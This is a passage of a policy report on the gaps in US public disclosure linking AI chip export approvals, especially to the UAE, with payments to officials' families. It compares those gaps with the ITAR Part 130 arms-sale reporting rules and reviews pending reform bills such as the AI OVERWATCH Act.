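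A consultant who helps a state fund choose servers would be exempt from registering, but one who asks the White House to loosen export rules for the fund's country should register. The case is less clear for a consultant who asks BIS to approve one purchase, because the fund could describe the purchase as ordinary commerce. That description becomes weaker as the deal depends more on relations between the two governments.

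FARA applies to agents, not to the foreign government itself, so nobody had to file a report on what Sheikh Tahnoon said when he brought the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge to the White House. The threat of prosecution has also weakened since February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

### Campaign and inaugural donations

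Federal campaigns, parties and political action committees must report the names and employers of donors who give more than $200 in total. They file quarterly or monthly for most of an election year, and must report large gifts faster shortly before an election. The Federal Election Commission publishes the reports. Foreign nationals and governments can't donate, though the American subsidiary of a foreign company can run a political action committee if Americans fund and control it.

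Money can still reach a campaign anonymously. A nonprofit that spends on politics usually doesn't have to name its donors, and if it gives to a political action committee, the committee reports only the nonprofit as the donor.

Inaugural committees can accept unlimited sums from American companies, but they must report gifts of $200 or more to the FEC within 90 days of the ceremony. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $239 million, and its report included $1 million from Nvidia. That entry is probably the clearest public record of money from a chip maker to a cause connected with the president. It does not show what Nvidia wanted, and many large companies with no interest in chips gave similar amounts.

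### Gifts to government projects

An official's annual report covers personal gifts. Trump's report for 2025 lists 11, worth more than $371,000 in total, including a $250,000 sculpture and Super Bowl tickets. The report does not cover gifts to the government, even if the president asked for them.

The public may learn little about such gifts, as the new White House ballroom shows. Donors pay for it through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall. In October 2025 the White House released a list of donors but not how much each had given. The list included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Lutnick family. It did not include Nvidia, but Huang soon said publicly that he had contributed.

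Five of those donors were also among the eight American companies that BIS approved for license-free chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. This overlap is weak evidence that they donated in exchange for approval, because they are among the world's largest buyers of AI chips and would have been obvious choices anyway. But outsiders cannot investigate further without the amounts and dates of the donations.

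The nonprofit must name its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy of its return omits their names. A donor with registered lobbyists may also have to disclose the gift in a twice-yearly report, because the president arguably designated the recipient. Which gifts appear in the public record therefore depends on which donors employ lobbyists and how the donors' lawyers interpret the rule.

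### Filings by listed companies

Listed companies report to the SEC what investors need to know. Large companies file an annual report within 60 days of the end of their financial year and quarterly reports within 40 days. They must also announce certain major events within four business days.

These filings have sometimes been the best source on chip policy. On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip in China. Nvidia told investors on April 15, before any official announcement, and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Its later filings reported the revenue from licensed sales to China and the terms of the 25 percent tariff.

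But the SEC's test is whether a reasonable investor would consider something important, and Nvidia has become so large that it can leave out a great deal. An order of 100,000 chips, about $4 billion at the price assumed earlier, is less than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer accounts for 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. If a server maker buys the chips and resells them, the final buyer may not count as Nvidia's customer.

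Listed buyers such as Oracle and Microsoft face the same test. They may report their total spending on data centers without mentioning a particular license. Abu Dhabi's private companies and state funds have no such duty to American investors.

The rules on large shareholdings apply mainly to listed companies. An investor that buys more than 5 percent of a listed company must identify itself publicly, usually within days, but the buyer of 49 percent of a private company has no equivalent duty. A private company that raises money under a common exemption from registration files a short notice with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale, but the notice does not name the investors.

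The government may still have the buyer's name on file. A US business must normally tell the Bureau of Economic Analysis within 45 days when a foreign investor buys 10 percent or more of it. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS, but by law it can use the information only for statistics. The Treasury had planned a wider register of companies' real owners, also closed to the public, but exempted American companies in March 2025.

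### One deal under all the rules

Suppose a foreign state fund wants 100,000 chips. In February 2027 it pays $200 million for 40 percent of a private company owned by a senior official's family. On March 1 it hires an American lobbying firm. A chip maker applies for the export license in April, the fund pledges in May to build a data center in Ohio, and BIS approves the export in June.

| Step | What becomes public, and when | What no filing has to show the public |
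|---|---|---|
| Fund buys into the family company | If the official, a spouse or a dependent child shares in the proceeds, the income is due by May 15, 2028, or August 13 with extensions. If only adult relatives do, nothing | The buyer's name, the contract and any side agreement |
| Fund hires a lobbying firm | The firm and its contract, by March 11, 2027. Its meetings and payments, by about October 11 | What the fund's ambassador and ministers tell officials |
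| Chip maker applies for a license | Nothing | The application and what each department recommended |
| Fund pledges a data center | Whatever the two governments choose to announce | The deadline, the penalty for missing it and any link to the license |
| BIS approves the export | Nothing, unless the Commerce Department announces it. The chip maker's total sales appear in its next quarterly report | The reasons for the approval |

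The official record of the family's income would appear at least 11 months after the approval. It would show only that a family company had sold a stake. To connect the sale with the chips, someone would have to learn the buyer's name from a leak, a lawsuit or a congressional investigation.

The lobbying firm's involvement is the first part of the deal to become public. It is also the easiest part for the fund to do without, because the fund could send its country's ambassador instead. If the firm decided that its work was purely commercial, it might register only under the lobbying law, and the public would not see the dates of its meetings.

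If the official were a career licensing officer, the family's income would appear only on a confidential form, if at all.

### Europe

In the European Union, member states decide on export licenses for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Commission publishes an annual report on the number and value of exports that member states authorized and refused, by type of item and destination. The figures often appear more than a year late, and the report omits the names of individual exporters and buyers.

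The United Kingdom publishes similar figures every quarter, listing the number and value of licenses it granted or refused for each country, with brief descriptions of the goods. A reader could learn within months that Britain had approved more computing equipment for the UAE, but not who was buying it.

The European Union and Britain both publish more about officials' meetings than the United States does. European commissioners and senior Commission officials must list their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks, giving the subject and the organization's name. British departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organizations every quarter. A similar American rule would have required disclosure of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's meetings with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whether or not Huang counted as a lobbyist.

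The European lists also have gaps. The Commission's list does not cover the national officials who approve most exports. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants but not a company's own staff, and departments often describe the purpose of a meeting in a few vague words.

European rules have also revealed some of World Liberty's income. Its October 2025 filings with EU regulators disclosed private sales of 3 billion tokens, which by Reuters' estimate earned the Trump family at least $460 million. Those filings were about protecting crypto investors, not about export controls or lobbying.

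### Whether any rule connects the payment to the chips

No US rule appears to require anyone to report a chip decision and a related private payment together. BIS does not have to ask license applicants what they or the buyer have paid to officials' relatives. Officials do not have to match their income against decisions their departments have made. The twice-yearly lobbying report comes closest. It can cover a payment to an official's company by a firm that also lobbies the government, but it does not have to mention a license.

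Congress has recently tightened reporting requirements only for export licenses. A law that Trump signed in August 2025 requires BIS to give Congress yearly details of license applications to supply certain blacklisted companies in China and other countries under arms embargoes. The law does not cover ordinary buyers in the Gulf or require disclosure of payments.

House Oversight Democrats complained in their January 2026 report that the public had no "visibility into" who was paying the Trump family through crypto. They were largely right about the buyers, though Trump eventually reported his own income from the sale. A committee with subpoena power could now compare the sale contract with the license files. For arms exports, by contrast, ITAR Part 130 already requires the applicant to report certain political contributions, fees and commissions connected with the arms sale.

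## How arms sales are disclosed, and whether chips could be treated the same way

American arms exporters have three disclosure duties that AI chip exporters do not. Congress gets advance notice of large sales, the State Department gets reports on what sellers paid to win them, and the Commerce Department gets reports on what sellers promised to invest or buy in the customer's country. These duties apply to defense goods, which the State Department licenses under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) instead, so the duties don't apply even when the buyer is the UAE's armed forces.

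### Notice to Congress

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the president to notify Congress before approving a large arms sale. For most countries, the threshold has long been $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other defense goods and services. Congress then has 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies, to pass a joint resolution stopping the sale. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, a $50 million threshold would cover any order of 1,250 chips or more. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025 would cost about $1.4 billion.

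Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing a resolution against it, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Trump used an emergency clause to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, and then vetoed the resolutions Congress passed to block the sales.

Still, the notice tells opponents when a sale is pending and lets them force a vote on it. In 2025 Senator Chris Murphy and other Democrats tried to block arms sales to the UAE and Qatar, citing MGX's use of World Liberty's stablecoin and the jet that Qatar had offered Trump. The Senate rejected both resolutions that June. No senator could force a similar vote on the chips that G42 was allowed to buy five months later.

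### What arms sellers report under Part 130

In 1975 and 1976, Senate investigators found that Lockheed, an American aircraft maker, had paid millions of dollars to officials and middlemen in Japan, the Netherlands, Italy and other countries. Transparency International U.S.'s *Comments on International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2026), a letter from the anti-corruption group to the State Department, notes that investigators linked payments like these to the fall of allied governments and the seizure of American companies' property. Congress told the State Department to collect reports on such payments, and the department issued the first version of what is now ITAR Part 130 in September 1976.

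The current rules, which the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2026) summarizes, cover sales of $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces. A seller must report if it or its vendors have paid, offered or agreed to pay either of the following to secure the sale:

- political contributions of $5,000 or more in total, meaning money or gifts to foreign officials, candidates, parties or governments;
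- fees or commissions of $100,000 or more in total, meaning payments to anyone else, of any nationality.

If a sales agent passes part of a fee to a minister, the seller must count that money as its own political contribution. The seller names the recipients in its report, but it can group small payments together as "miscellaneous".

The best feature of Part 130 is that the State Department can't grant the license until the seller has either reported the payments or explained why it can't yet do so. This gives officials the information before they decide, which none of the filings that apply to chips does.

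The reports have been useful. Transparency International U.S. says that over two decades the department caught companies that had hidden or misreported payments, and that the department's findings supported enforcement actions for conduct in seven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Japan. The reports are also often the department's only record of foreign middlemen, many of whom have not had to register as arms brokers since 2013.

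### The plan to loosen Part 130

On June 15, 2026, the State Department proposed doubling all the thresholds, to $1 million for the sale, $10,000 for contributions and $200,000 for fees. It last raised the sales threshold, to $500,000, in July 1993, and calculated that this amount had the buying power of about $1.14 million in January 2026. It proposed doubling the other two thresholds to keep all three in the same proportion.

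Suppose an American company sells $20 million of radar equipment to a foreign air force. It pays a local consultant $150,000, and the consultant gives $6,000 to the defense minister's party. Both payments are above today's reporting thresholds. The proposal would raise those thresholds enough that the company would not have to report either payment.

The other change would replace the Part 130 statement in license applications with annual reporting. A company would report the past year's payments when it renews its registration with the department. If a company renewed in October 2027, paid a commission in November and got its license in January 2028, the department might not learn of the commission until October 2028, nine months after approving the sale.

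An annual report makes sense because sellers now often have to estimate commissions that depend on winning the contract, and they send the same information several times in different formats. CM Trade Law's *State Department Proposes ITAR Part 130 Amendments to Reduce Defense Sales Reporting* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the change will make reporting simpler for industry and more informative for the government. Transparency International U.S. also supports periodic reports on a standard electronic form, though it wanted them to be frequent and wanted officials to check them against license requests.

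The department estimates that the number of companies filing would fall from 57 to 47, and their total filing time from 450 hours a year to 235. At the department's figure of $81.72 an hour, the whole arms industry would save only about $17,600 a year.

The comment period closed on August 14, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The old thresholds and the duty to report before getting a license therefore still apply.

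### The evidence from corrupt arms deals

Transparency International, the worldwide group, has collected more than 70 major arms deals from the past three decades that involved alleged or proven corruption. Its American branch counted the warning signs that concerned middlemen:

| Warning sign | Cases |
|---|---|
| The middleman had ties to senior officials or others in politics | 19 |
| Large payments did not match the work done | 19 |
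| The middleman had a history of misconduct | 10 |
| The middleman looked like a shell company | 6 |

These counts are useful for deciding what to look for, but they don't show how well each sign predicts corruption. The group chose the deals because someone had alleged or proved wrongdoing, and it gives no figures for clean deals, where well-connected middlemen may be just as common. Even the two most frequent signs appeared in only about a quarter of the cases.

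The group mainly criticizes the Part 130 form for having no field for the purpose of a payment. Officials see who was paid and how much, but not what the recipient did for the money, how the parties set the amount, or whether it depended on winning the sale. Companies already have to work out most of this, because Part 130 exempts payments for specific goods or services at a fair price. A company that decides a $300,000 consulting contract is fairly priced does not report it, and nobody at the State Department reviews that decision.

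The group also objects to the miscellaneous category, which omits recipients' names. The category now covers fees of up to $50,000, and the proposal would raise the limit to $100,000. In an April 2025 federal indictment, prosecutors allege that arms traffickers paid about $35,000 to get a Tanzanian certificate for 50 rifles that were really meant for a Mexican drug cartel. Part 130 would not have covered that deal, but the sum shows how little a false document can cost. False documents about the final user are a problem for chips too.

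### Reports on offsets

BIS also collects the reports on offsets, such as an arms seller's promise to build a local factory or order from local suppliers. Each year, American companies report new contracts with offset agreements worth more than $5 million and what they have done to meet earlier promises. BIS then publishes totals without naming the companies.

For example, an aircraft maker might sell $1 billion of jets and promise $600 million of business in return. If it then spends $50 million on local parts, the foreign government might count that as $100 million toward the promise. The company reports both figures, so BIS can tell how much of the credited amount was actually spent.

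Under the UAE framework, matching investment goes from the buyer to the seller's country, the reverse of an offset, so the offset rules would not apply even if they covered chips. The same reporting format would still work well. An annual report could list what Emirati investors had promised in return for chips, what they had spent, and what officials had credited to them. It would show, for instance, whether shares the UAE already owned counted toward its pledge.

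American policy on offsets makes matching investment harder to defend. Since 1990 the government has refused to encourage offsets or to commit American companies to them, and Congress has found that some are inefficient and distort the market. Requiring chip buyers to invest in the United States might distort the market in the same way, though the United States would gain instead of the foreign buyer.

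### A chip deal under the arms rules

If BIS copied Part 130 for chips, it would learn about some payments that nobody reports to it now. A chip maker that paid a Gulf minister's cousin 2 percent of an order would have to report the commission. So would a chip maker that paid an American official's brother to help win the sale, because the rule covers fees to recipients of any nationality. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a payment for help with the license.

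But a chip rule copied from Part 130 would miss the case that has caused the most concern, the sale of 49 percent of World Liberty to a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon. Part 130 covers payments by the seller and its vendors and agents, but this money came from the buyer's side. It also covers only sales to armed forces, and G42 is not an armed force. Finally, a payment counts only if someone made it to secure the sale, and World Liberty says its deal had nothing to do with chips. If that is true, no one would have had to report the payment.

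To catch such a payment, the rule would have to cover payments by the buyer rather than the seller. The chip maker would ask its buyer to list what the buyer, its owners and the companies they control had paid in the past few years to American officials, their relatives (including adult children) or businesses that any of them own. The list would include every payment above a threshold, whatever its stated purpose, since the parties to a corrupt deal would claim an innocent purpose. Arms sellers already collect statements from their vendors and agents about payments, so asking a customer for one would be a modest extension.

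Under such a rule, G42 would have had to disclose the $500 million stake in its 2025 license application if Tahnoon controlled both companies, as reported. The officials who handled the application would then have known about the payment, and a congressional committee could have found it in the file, though the disclosure would not have shown that the money bought anything.

Approved buyers in the UAE no longer need licenses, so BIS would have to collect the statement when a company applies to join the approved list and every year after that.

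### Proposals for reform

Some members of Congress want to make the rules for chips more like those for arms sales, while other reforms are not in any known bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act: notice to Congress before chip exports to China and some other countries | Brian Mast in the House; Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren in the Senate | In the House's final defense bill, awaiting a vote |
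| Chip Security Act: security mechanisms in exported chips | Bill Huizenga in the House; Tom Cotton in the Senate | In the same defense bill |
| Published terms for access to chips | No known bill; the analyst Pablo Chavez wants published criteria | Proposal only |
| HONEST Act: limits on elected officials' investments | Josh Hawley in the Senate | Approved by a committee in July 2025; apparently no further |
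| End Crypto Corruption Act: ban on officials profiting from crypto ventures | Jeff Merkley and Chuck Schumer in the Senate | Introduced in May 2025; apparently no further |
| Disclosure of a buyer's owners and its payments to officials | No known bill | Idea only |

### Congressional review of chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the arms-sale procedure most directly. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the think tank FDD, supports the bill and says it would apply the process "used since 1976 for arms sales" to chips. The House version would give Congress 30 days to review an export and allow it to block the export by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

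The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS to notify two committees by sending them the license application and the proposed license, with the number of chips, the final user and "any and all license conditions". BIS would also have to certify that the export would not help a hostile military or reduce the supply of chips for Americans, and include the analysis behind each certification.

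Senior members of the two committees can already obtain license files on request, but they have to know what to ask for. Under the bill, the files would arrive before the decision, along with the government's reasons for approving the export. An investment pledge would appear among the conditions only if officials had written it into the license.

The notice would not have covered the Gulf deals. The Senate bill applies to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state could add only countries under US arms embargoes. The bill would also exempt trusted American companies from the usual license for many chips they keep under their own control outside those countries. This would speed up projects with allies but leave fewer license files to examine.

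Under the House version, no entity based mainly in a country of concern could own more than 10 percent of one of those trusted companies, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. That limit addresses Chinese influence, but an American company that was 49 percent Emirati could still meet it.

Support for the bill grew in both parties after Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia has since rehired as chief executive, testified about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House had included the bill in the final version of the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the defense bill's text, released on December 8,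 runs to more than 4,000 pages and that the House could vote on it that week.

The Business Times describes the measure mainly as blocking sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If the measure still includes review by Congress, that review would matter mostly for weaker chips such as the H200, because BIS would have to refuse licenses for the stronger chips and so would have none to send to Congress.

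A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. Warren and Banks also sponsored that bill, which would have made chip makers certify that American customers came first. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of that year's defense bill, according to Mondaq, but Congress dropped it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for leaving the new chip provisions out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Delay is a fair concern. A month's delay matters little for a warship that takes years to build, but it is about 2 percent of the working life of a chip that lasts four years. The Senate bill also doubles the wait to 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away. Congress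 could reduce the burden by reviewing only large orders, as it does for arms.

The Chip Security Act would fill a different gap. Huizenga's amendment to the House defense bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms in exported chips. If these could confirm a chip's location, BIS could check whether the chips sent to Abu Dhabi were still there. The mechanisms would not show what anyone had paid for the approval, and critics warn that they could create security holes.

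### Publishing the terms

BIS could publish the terms of its investment bargains without a new law. A short annual report modeled on the offset reports could give the ratio of investment to chips, the deadline, the amount spent and the number of chips shipped. Congress and the public could then check the UAE embassy's claim that the country is ahead of its targets.

Negotiators will object that if one country's terms are published, the next country will ask for the same. BIS also protects arms companies by publishing only totals, which would hide little about chip sales in a country with two or three approved buyers. But the Commerce Department has already announced how many chips G42, Humain and Qatar may buy, so it evidently does not regard those figures as trade secrets. It could publish the other details a year late and leave out prices and customers.

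Transparency International U.S. proposes a similar compromise for Part 130. The State Department would publish the kinds of warning signs it screens for, but keep the exact thresholds secret so companies can't evade them. BIS already publishes its warning signs for smuggling this way, and could do the same for the kinds of conditions it attaches to licenses.

### Limits on officials' investments

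Hawley's HONEST Act would stop members of Congress, the president, the vice president, their spouses and their dependent children from holding or trading individual stocks and similar assets. It would therefore restrict the president, whom section 208 does not cover. But the limits would begin with each elected official's next term, so they would not apply to Trump's Nvidia shares while he is in office. They also would not apply to adult children.

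The End Crypto Corruption Act more directly targets companies like World Liberty. It would bar the president, members of Congress, senior officials and their immediate families from profiting by issuing or promoting crypto assets. An investor who wanted to enrich an official's family could still buy into the family's property company or data centers.

Opponents argue that forced sales are costly and keep capable people out of government, and that Congress may not be able to impose such limits on a president. Enforcing them against a sitting president would also depend on the Justice Department, which he controls.

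### Disclosure by the buyer

Requiring a statement from the buyer would avoid most of these difficulties, because no official would have to sell assets or step aside. BIS could refuse to process an application without the statement, whether the official concerned was a licensing officer or the president.

The statement that names the buyer's owners also has to list the payments, because the names alone would not be enough. An officer who knew that Tahnoon chaired G42 could not have connected him with World Liberty while World Liberty's investors were secret.

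The statement would cost little if it took five hours, the State Department's estimate for an annual Part 130 report. At $81.72 an hour, that is about $409 per buyer, or roughly $41,000 a year for 100 buyers. Large state funds with hundreds of holdings would spend more, and some would resent questions about a ruling family's private investments. They could refuse to answer and buy non-American chips, but those are not as good as the best American ones.

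False answers are a more serious weakness. American prosecutors can't easily reach a fund in Abu Dhabi, and a chip maker has little reason to question a customer's statement closely. BIS could revoke the license or take the buyer off the approved list, but only if it learned that the statement was false. Even then, the official who had to act might work for the person whose family received the money. ECRA's secrecy rules would also normally keep the statement from the public. The statement would be much harder to ignore if a copy went automatically to both parties' leaders on the two committees, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would require for license applications.
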